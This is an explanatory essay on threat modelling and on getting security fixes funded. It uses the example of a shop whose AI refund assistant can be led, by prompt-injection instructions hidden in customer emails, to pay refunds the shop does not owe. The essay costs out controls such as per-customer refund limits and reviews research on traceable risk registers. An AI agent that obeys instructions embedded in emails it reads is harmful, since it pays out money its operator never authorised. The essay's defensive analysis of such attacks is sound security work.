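Suppose the shop starts selling coffee machines for $450, and the engineers raise the limit to $500 a call so that the assistant can refund them. The one-line entry would still read "prompt injection, medium", but the longer entry makes this change a review trigger, so the security lead rechecks the assumptions. If every attacker asks for the full amount instead of an average of $150, the expected loss is now 120 × 5 × $500, or $300,000 a year, compared with $120,000 under the old limit. An attacker would need only 12 calls, instead of 30, to use up the board's annual limit.

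The answer changes if the engineers have built C1 by then. Somebody who bought a $35 kettle can get back only $35, whatever the limit on each call. Somebody who bought a $450 coffee machine could already get the full price back under the old limit, in three calls of $200, $200 and $50. Raising the limit therefore doesn't increase the most that anyone can take from one order. Because the entry is traceable, the team can see this, record it and leave the rating alone, which can save them work.

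A lower limit is more likely to mislead people. If the engineers cut it to $50, a manager who has only the one-line entry might reasonably reduce the rating to "low". But under the assumptions in the longer entry, the loss would be 120 × 5 × $50, or $30,000 a year, still five times what the board will accept. The loss may be even higher, because an attacker who gets only $50 at a time has a reason to ask more than five times.

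### TRACE and the evidence behind each link

A link can be wrong, or somebody can invent one to fill the column. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) proposes a threat modelling method that requires evidence for each link. The method grew out of security reviews of blockchain systems, and its name stands for the five things an analyst must list: threat actors, roles, assets, critical invariants (rules that must always hold) and edges (places where trust, data, value or control passes from one domain to another). The shop's rule against refunding more than a customer has paid is an invariant.

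Every item in the model needs a source, such as a design document or an interview, or a label marking it as inferred. Each threat must link to a part of the system, each attack tree to a ranked threat, and each step at the bottom of a tree to a fact or a stated assumption. Recommendations must link to something earlier in this chain. If the analyst can't trace a claim, they remove it, rewrite it as an assumption or list it as an open question. Under these rules, the analyst could keep the guess that one attack in four succeeds only by labelling it an assumption.

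Beyer allows language models to read the source documents and draft much of this, while senior reviewers approve each stage and make the final judgements on severity. That approval matters for the shop because its design document still lists employee approval of every refund, a step the engineers dropped before launch. A language model that read the document could report the safeguard as fact and cite the page, and the claim would be wrong even though it could be traced to a source. Beyer accepts that a threat model can be no better than its sources.

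TRACE's handling of permissions would also help with T6. In many methods, analysts check whether somebody can do something they are not allowed to do, but the assistant is allowed to make refunds. Beyer wants analysts to ask what each actor could cause with the powers it already has.

The evidence for TRACE is thin. Beyer, who invented it, compares it with nine established frameworks and gives only TRACE full marks for traceability. The method comes from professional practice and has not been tested in a controlled study. Beyer also acknowledges that it takes more modelling than a quick pass with STRIDE, and that two analysts may still rank the same threats differently.

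### Can rules produce the rating?

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to remove that last difference by calculating ratings from files that anyone can inspect. An assessor looks for evidence of each control, such as a configuration file or a scan report, and scores the control from 0 to 3 on a written scale. For limits on how often somebody can call a system, for example, 0 means no limit and 3 means a limit that adapts to circumstances.

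Fixed rules turn these scores into a rating for each attack technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. ATLAS lists mitigations for each technique, and Huang and colleagues match every mitigation to controls, some of them mandatory and others alternatives to one another. The strength of a mitigation is then:

strength = the smaller of (lowest score among the mandatory controls) and (highest score among the alternatives)

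If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the alternatives score 0 and 2, the mitigation's strength is 1. A technique gets the worst feasibility rating, 3, if any of its core mitigations has a strength of 0. It gets the best rating, 0, only if every core mitigation has a strength of 3 and every optional one at least 2. Anyone who doubts a rating can trace it back through the mitigation and the control to a file.

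In one of several tests of the framework, Huang and colleagues used a program that searches for counterexamples to check 302 statements about the rules, including that a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible. The program found no counterexamples. This shows that the rules are consistent, but not that real attackers find a technique rated 1 harder than one rated 3.

The researchers also rated five open-source AI projects against 54 techniques. Only 15 of the framework's 62 controls leave evidence in a public code repository, and the assessor scored a control as 0 if the evidence was missing. All five projects scored 0 for threat modelling because their repositories held no evidence of it, though some may keep a private threat model. In copies of two projects, the researchers then added an automatic inventory of software components and a scan for faults in the code. In each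 copy, the rating for one of the 54 techniques fell from 1 to 0. The effect is small, but an auditor can trace it to particular files, which was the aim.

The scoring still depends on the assessor's judgment. When a second assessor rescored two of the projects, the two assessors agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores and were within one level on 29. They tended to disagree where documentation described a practice that no software enforced. Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to affect the ratings much. However, seven of the twelve disagreements were between 0 and a higher score, and a single 0 for a mandatory control can give a technique the worst rating.

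The choice of rules also affects whether a register is useful. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all 54 techniques got the worst rating in all five projects, and strengthening eight of the controls did not change any rating. A register built on those rules would be fully traceable but would not help anyone decide what to fix first.

The framework would give the shop only part of the answer. Like the carmakers' feasibility score, its rating leaves out how often anyone will attempt an attack. The system's owner has to supply the impact, which Huang and colleagues set at the same level for every technique in their tests. The engineers would probably also have to add a cap on refunds per order to the list of controls and write a scale for it themselves, because it is so specific to the shop.

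### The cost of keeping links current

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to map risks and benefits "for all components of the AI system", as quoted in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). This can take a lot of work. If the shop's register has 50 risks and each takes an hour to link to components, controls and tests, the first pass takes 50 hours. If the engineers make three changes a week, checking each one against the register for ten minutes adds 26 hours a year.

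The rules for calculating ratings also need upkeep. Under Huang and colleagues' framework, a team that changes any rule must rebuild the whole set and repeat the checks. A team that adopted every monthly ATLAS release would do this twelve times a year.

Links that nobody maintains can do more damage than a vague entry. Suppose an engineer switches C1 off during the Christmas rush because it is holding up refunds for return postage, and forgets to switch it back on. The register would still list C1 as built and tested, so people would wrongly conclude that the refund tool is safe. An entry that said only "prompt injection, medium" would not lead them to that conclusion.

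The shop can avoid most of this work by linking only the risks that depend on the assistant's design. A warehouse fire does not, so its entry needs no component from the diagram. If ten of the 50 risks do, the first pass takes ten hours. One of those ten has an expected loss of $90,000, so the time is worth spending even if that estimate is ten times too high.

Engineers can also put links to the register in the code. A comment beside the $200 limit can give the entry number, 014, so that whoever changes the limit knows which entry to check. The test for C1 can run automatically whenever someone changes the refund tool or its settings, and would have failed on the day the engineer switched the cap off. A person has to update the guesses, because no test fails when more customers start sending attack emails. The security lead could search a sample of recent emails every three months and use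 it to revise the estimate of 480 attempts.

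## What goes wrong when a threat model never reaches the people who pay for fixes?

The shop could make its second estimate only because the security lead took the threat model to the service owner. Suppose that conversation had never happened. After the whiteboard session, the engineers photograph the diagram. In their task tracker, they enter T6, the email that makes the assistant pay refunds the shop does not owe. They also note one possible fix, C2, a monthly limit on each customer's refunds that would take about three weeks to build.

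The lead engineer plans work two weeks at a time and never has three weeks to spare. At each planning meeting, the team postpones T6 to the next period to finish something customers have asked for. Six months later, somebody tidying the tracker closes T6 as "won't fix".

By then, the lead engineer has made thirteen small decisions about the order of work, each within an engineer's authority. Going by the second estimate, those decisions together amount to accepting a loss of $7,500 a month. That is so far above the board's limit that even the service owner could not have accepted it without asking the board. The service owner's register still lists refund fraud as an accepted risk of $1,500 a year. Anyone who checked either record would think somebody had dealt with the problem.

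### Which findings need no executive?

Many findings need no decision about money, so sending every one to the service owner would not help. An engineer can deal with T3, in which a customer denies asking for a refund, by adding the email's ID to the log entry for each payment. An engineer can deal with T2, in which somebody edits the returns policy, by restricting who may change the file. Each job takes an afternoon, and arranging a meeting about it could take longer. Shostack gives similar examples on the Shostack + Friends Blog, such as encrypting data that crosses a network and strengthening login checks.

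In *From Gut Feel to Gains*, Verslegers proposes a similar division of security spending, a pyramid made up of basic hygiene, measures that laws or regulators require, and measures aimed at particular risks. Organisations would calculate the financial return for only some measures, so they would not have to prove, for example, that a password policy pays for itself.

A finding should go to the service owner when the fix would take more time than the engineers can commit on their own, as C2 would, or would change the work of people outside the team. C1, the cap on total refunds per order, might take only a few days to build, but customer service staff would then have to refund return postage by hand. A proposal to do nothing can also need the owner's approval. The team wants to accept an occasional slow afternoon under T5, but the staff who would hear the complaints work for the service owner.

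### New York City Cyber Command

The most detailed evidence of findings turning into fixes comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues reported in *The Battle for New York* (2018) that they taught threat modelling to 25 of the command's 67 staff, none of whom had practised it before. Each person attended a one-hour class and then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job.

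The method came from military planning. Participants identified the one asset that the rest of their work depended on, such as a firewall or a relationship with another agency. They then worked out what that asset needed, what could take those things away, and how to prevent it. This took 37 minutes on average.

The 25 participants proposed 147 mitigations. They reported that 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders judged 16 of the 25 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. A manager could not have estimated the cost of one of the other nine, which consisted of a test of the backup system plus "Better change control. Better roll back procedures."

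Within a week, six participants in New York had turned a wall of their main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which they worked through in two-week periods. The shop's lead engineer also planned in two-week periods, but the New York board helped staff show senior leaders what they were achieving. The leaders later moved the board into project management software and held "demo days" for finished work.

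After 120 days, the organisation had introduced eight categories of control from the plans. Stevens and colleagues could measure the results of three:

| What staff did | Result over the 120 days |
|---|---|
| Put 1,331 new sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring | Staff found and responded to 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| Required a second login check for 80 accounts | The check stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges |
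| Invited outside researchers to look for flaws for 24 hours | 17 researchers found three unknown flaws in a public web server, which staff fixed |

Stevens and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of this would have happened anyway. The participants were volunteers, and a second login check was already standard advice. The organisation's lead engineer for the sensors said all 541 attempts could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody knows how many would have.

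The study is also a weak guide to findings whose fixes need extra money. Stevens and colleagues present the results as what an organisation can achieve with its existing resources, without new technology or staff. The leaders in the study had invited employees to take part and helped judge the plans, so they already supported the work. The shop's engineers had no such support for T6, and they needed three weeks that were not in their budget.

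### Seven Dutch organisations

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports that findings from threat models often stalled in the large organisations it studied. The researchers interviewed 13 people from seven organisations, in sectors such as finance, energy and transport, between August 2022 and February 2023. The security team pursued some severe problems, but the development team was usually responsible for the rest. Whether that team acted depended partly on its product owner, who sets its priorities. "Our product owner doesn't think that's exciting enough right now," said one interviewee.

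Managers rarely attended the threat modelling sessions. Some had no time, and others feared the discussion would be too technical. Those who missed a session might receive a report afterwards, but could not always interpret it. Some flaws remained until testers found them again in a penetration test, an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission.

Timing made the problem worse, because security teams were working through a backlog of high-risk systems that were already running, when a design flaw can be very hard to fix. Threat modelling worked better when it came early. Participants said that one threat model, made while an organisation was choosing what to buy, later prevented a ransomware attack.

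Many interviewees expected that if threat modelling were compulsory, teams would do it only to meet the requirement. Verreydt and colleagues instead recommend making product owners and managers aware of its benefits, so that they give developers time for it.

The study gives no percentages because so few people were interviewed. All of them worked in security, and most were advocates of threat modelling. A product owner might have called it sensible to leave the same finding unfixed, because the risk was small and customers needed a feature more than the fix.

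A larger survey suggests that poor reporting is common. For IriusRisk's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, members of a practitioners' community surveyed more than 60 organisations. Of the respondents, 52% did not report regularly to management, and only 25% had a dashboard for their threat models. IriusRisk sells threat modelling software and supports the community, so the respondents probably take the subject more seriously than most companies do.

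It is easier to find out whether companies value threat modelling than whether they pay to fix what it finds. In Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), 77% of 130 respondents at North American companies with at least 500 developers called threat modelling a top priority. Security Compass, which also sells threat modelling software, published figures on the time the work takes and the flaws respondents believe it prevents, but not on the share of findings that managers paid to fix.

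### What is known about AI teams?

No study seems to have followed an AI system's threat model from the first findings to a spending decision. The closest is *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, which covers a system at one small company. Like the shop's assistant, the system reads customers' emails, but it produces market reports instead of paying refunds. The researchers applied three threat modelling methods to it and gave the results to seven of the company's developers.

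The developers said that before they could adopt such a method, they would want its findings to go into their ticketing system with clear owners. They also wanted templates and short training sessions. These were first impressions from developers who had read about the methods but not used them. The researchers did not track which flaws the company fixed.

None of the three methods identified "excessive agency", a standard term for giving a model more power than it should have, as with the shop's refund tool. Two of them did identify prompt injection. A team that relied on one of those two might therefore find prompt injection but have nothing to tell a budget holder about the money it could cost.

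The security testing company Cobalt publishes figures on how often organisations fix flaws found by its penetration testers, though not flaws identified by threat models. Organisations had fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws in language model applications, the lowest share for any type of application Cobalt tested, according to *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, a summary of its 2026 report. *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, from the year before, gave 21% for generative AI applications, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of flaw.

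Lack of money is only one possible reason for the low rate. Cobalt's chief technology officer blames it largely on problems inside the models, which customers often cannot fix themselves. The shop cannot fix prompt injection itself, but it can still limit how much the refund tool pays out.

Cobalt's survey of 450 security professionals also found that 57% of top executives believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the fixing agreed. An executive who thinks the work is on schedule has little reason to pay for more of it.

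Some concerns never reach a backlog. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is a field study of an AI organisation with a supportive team for "responsible AI", which covers harms such as bias, privacy violations and safety problems. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with one project, the data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". In the study, most practitioners outside the governance team dismissed such questions in much the same way. Better reporting to managers would not have helped, because these practitioners had identified no concerns to report.

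### What persuades an executive to pay?

ISACA wants executives involved in threat modelling from the first step. They would set the risk appetite and approve the controls and the list of most important assets. First, the chief executive and the heads of finance and operations would meet a security leader to define what the business most needs to protect. The security team would then choose one important function, such as taking payments, and trace it from end to end. The executives would ask what a failure would cost. The group would then pick one improvement and repeat the exercise regularly.

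ISACA says executives don't need deep technical knowledge for this. It says some of the most successful programmes had champions with little of it, but gives no examples. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026) offers some support. The security chiefs, directors and regulators interviewed for it stressed that organisations should consider cyber risk when they make strategic decisions. These interviews show what people in the field recommend, but not what gets fixes funded.

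Involving directors may achieve little if they don't know what to ask. Most of the experts interviewed for *Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how boards oversee security, said that boards without expertise often ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or react to an incident in the news. Some boards rely on the security chief to teach them how to supervise security, which makes it hard to challenge what that person tells them.

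Shostack writes that passionate speeches about risk don't work on executives and leave security staff frustrated. Executives mostly pick the project that serves customers better, so he thinks proposing an inexpensive fix that causes little rework or interruption can be more persuasive than announcing "this is a CVSS 9.4" (a severity score out of ten).

Older interviews support his point that executives worry about whether a project will get done. *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (Moore, Dynes and Chang, 2015) drew on semi-structured interviews with 40 executives and was sponsored by IBM, according to TechDecisions' *Study Finds Interesting Data on How Companies Are Managing Cyber Risk* (2015). TechDecisions reported Moore as saying that some senior managers hesitated to fund projects fully because they feared the security chief lacked the staff to carry them out. Others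 wanted to spend money faster than the chief could hire. The researchers cautioned that such findings do not generalise to the whole profession, and the findings are now eleven years old.

Managers' comments fit both ISACA's focus on business consequences and Shostack's concern with cost and customers. For *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,083 executives and managers in Europe and North America. Only about one in ten saw cyber defence as purely a necessary expense. One manager expected the cost to put the board off, but thought that avoiding downtime and gaining customers' trust would justify it. Another called security necessary "but not always prioritized", so a favourable opinion in a survey does not guarantee a budget.

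Information about attackers also often fails to drive decisions. Only 26% of security chiefs said it drives theirs in SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026). People seem to find a report more useful when it helps them act. In *I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024) found that users of threat reports could act directly on descriptions of threats and suggested fixes, and treated priority rankings as a supplement.

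ISACA and Shostack disagree less than their advice suggests. ISACA wants security staff to talk about lost money and downtime rather than firewalls and servers. Shostack accepts that when a decision is hard, executives may ask how likely and how bad a threat is. None of these studies compared the two approaches, for example by giving similar managers the same finding with either a score or a price. For a finding like T6, whose fix is neither cheap nor obviously worth the money, it makes sense to start with the options and their costs, then use a risk estimate to choose between them.

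The service owner also has to understand the flaw. Naor Penso, security chief of the AI company Cerebras Systems, suggests an analogy in Help Net Security's *AI isn't one system, and your threat model shouldn't be either*. No car dealership would let a new salesperson approve an 80% discount, and its general manager knows why without a technical explanation. The security lead could similarly ask the service owner whether a new employee should be able to refund the same customer five times without approval.

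### Who should receive the threat model?

Under UK guidance, the threat model goes to the team that designs the service, the service owner and the staff who watch for attacks. Government Security Group also includes the senior responsible officer and the head of cyber security, and suggests turning sticky notes and whiteboard drawings into an accessible format before sharing them. At the shop, the engineers, the service owner and the security lead would cover most of these roles.

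Budget holders also need something shorter. In Government Security Group's *Responding to and mitigating security risks*, the team compares treatments in a table whenever there is more than one, so that risk owners and budget holders can see the advantages and drawbacks. The factors include how well each control would work and for how long, what it would cost, and how much effort it would take to build and maintain. The senior responsible owner and service owner then give their views and approve the plan.

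The approved plan goes back to the delivery team in plain English. Government Security Group also asks teams to record their assumptions and to hand over the threat model when the service goes live. Otherwise, the people who take over the service may not learn which flaws the project team left in it.

For the shop, one page with a table of options would probably be enough, with the full threat model attached. The service owner does not need T1 to T5 to decide on T6, and could easily miss T6 among them.

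### The funding case for the refund limit

Suppose the service owner rules out C1 because the shop has too few staff left to refund return postage by hand. The remaining options are to do nothing, introduce C2 with a monthly limit of $200 per customer, or choose C6, which removes the refund tool and has staff make every refund.

C2 would cost $20,000 in its first year, made up of $12,000 for three weeks of the engineers' time and $8,000 for staff to help honest customers who exceed the limit. For C6, suppose one conversation in ten leads to a refund and each refund takes three minutes of staff time. That is 2,400 hours a year, or $60,000 at $25 an hour. Fraud losses would return to $1,500 a year, their level before the shop had the assistant.

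| Option | Cost in the first year | Expected fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| C2: limit each customer to $200 a month | $20,000 | $18,000 | $38,000 |
| C6: staff make all refunds | $60,000 | $1,500 | $61,500 |

C2 has the lowest total, but all the fraud figures for the assistant depend on the guess that 120 attacks a year will succeed. The service owner can avoid relying on that guess by asking how many successes would make C2 worth buying:

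1. Without the limit, a successful attacker takes five refunds of $150, or $750. With it, the tool pays the first $150 and refuses a second refund of the same size. C2 therefore saves $600 for each success.
2. Dividing the $20,000 cost by $600 gives 33.3, so C2 pays for itself above about 33 successes a year.
3. If one attempt in four succeeds, 33.3 successes require about 133 attempts.
4. The assistant handles 480,000 conversations a year, so 133 attempts is one in every 3,600 conversations.

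The service owner could not decide whether to spend $20,000 from a rating of "high" alone, even if everyone agreed on the rating. With the threshold, the security lead can investigate whether more than one in 3,600 conversations contain an attempt. Last month's 40,000 conversations would include about 11 with an attempt at that rate, and 40 at the guessed rate of one in 1,000. The security lead can search them for instructions to the assistant and count the attempts. Finding 30 would support buying C2, but finding two would be less conclusive because a search can miss well-disguised attempts.

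The shop expects 120 successes, but C2 would still pay for itself with a third of that, so the guess can be well off without changing the decision. Some other assumptions matter more, such as the share of attempts that succeed. If only one attempt in 40 succeeded, C2 would need at least one attempt in every 360 conversations to pay for itself, and the guessed rate of attempts is lower than that. The engineers should therefore test attack emails on a copy of the assistant before they start building.

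An attacker could also bypass C2 by opening several accounts. If half the successful attackers did this and still took $750, the average saving would fall to $300 and the threshold would rise to about 67 successes, or one attempt in 1,800 conversations. C2 would still be worth buying at the guessed rate. After the first year, when the shop pays only $8,000 for staff, the original threshold would fall to about 13 successes.

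The board's limit is a separate test, and C2 can pass one while failing the other:

| Successes a year | Fraud without C2 | Fraud with C2 | Saving after paying for C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $6,000 | $1,200 | –$15,200 |
| 20 | $15,000 | $3,000 | –$8,000 |
| 40 | $30,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 120 | $90,000 | $18,000 | $52,000 |

At 20 successes, the shop would lose more to fraud than the board allows, but C2 would cost more than it saved. The service owner could look for a cheaper control or decide that staying within the limit is worth the extra $8,000. At 120 successes, C2 would save a lot of money but still leave losses at three times the limit. The shop would also need another control, such as the alerts in C5, or the board's agreement to accept more fraud.

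The service owner may also want the engineers to spend those three weeks on a parcel-tracking page that customers keep requesting. With the table, the owner can compare the $52,000 that C2 is expected to save with what the page might earn. Choosing the page would leave an expected loss of 15 times the board's limit, so the owner would have to ask the board first.
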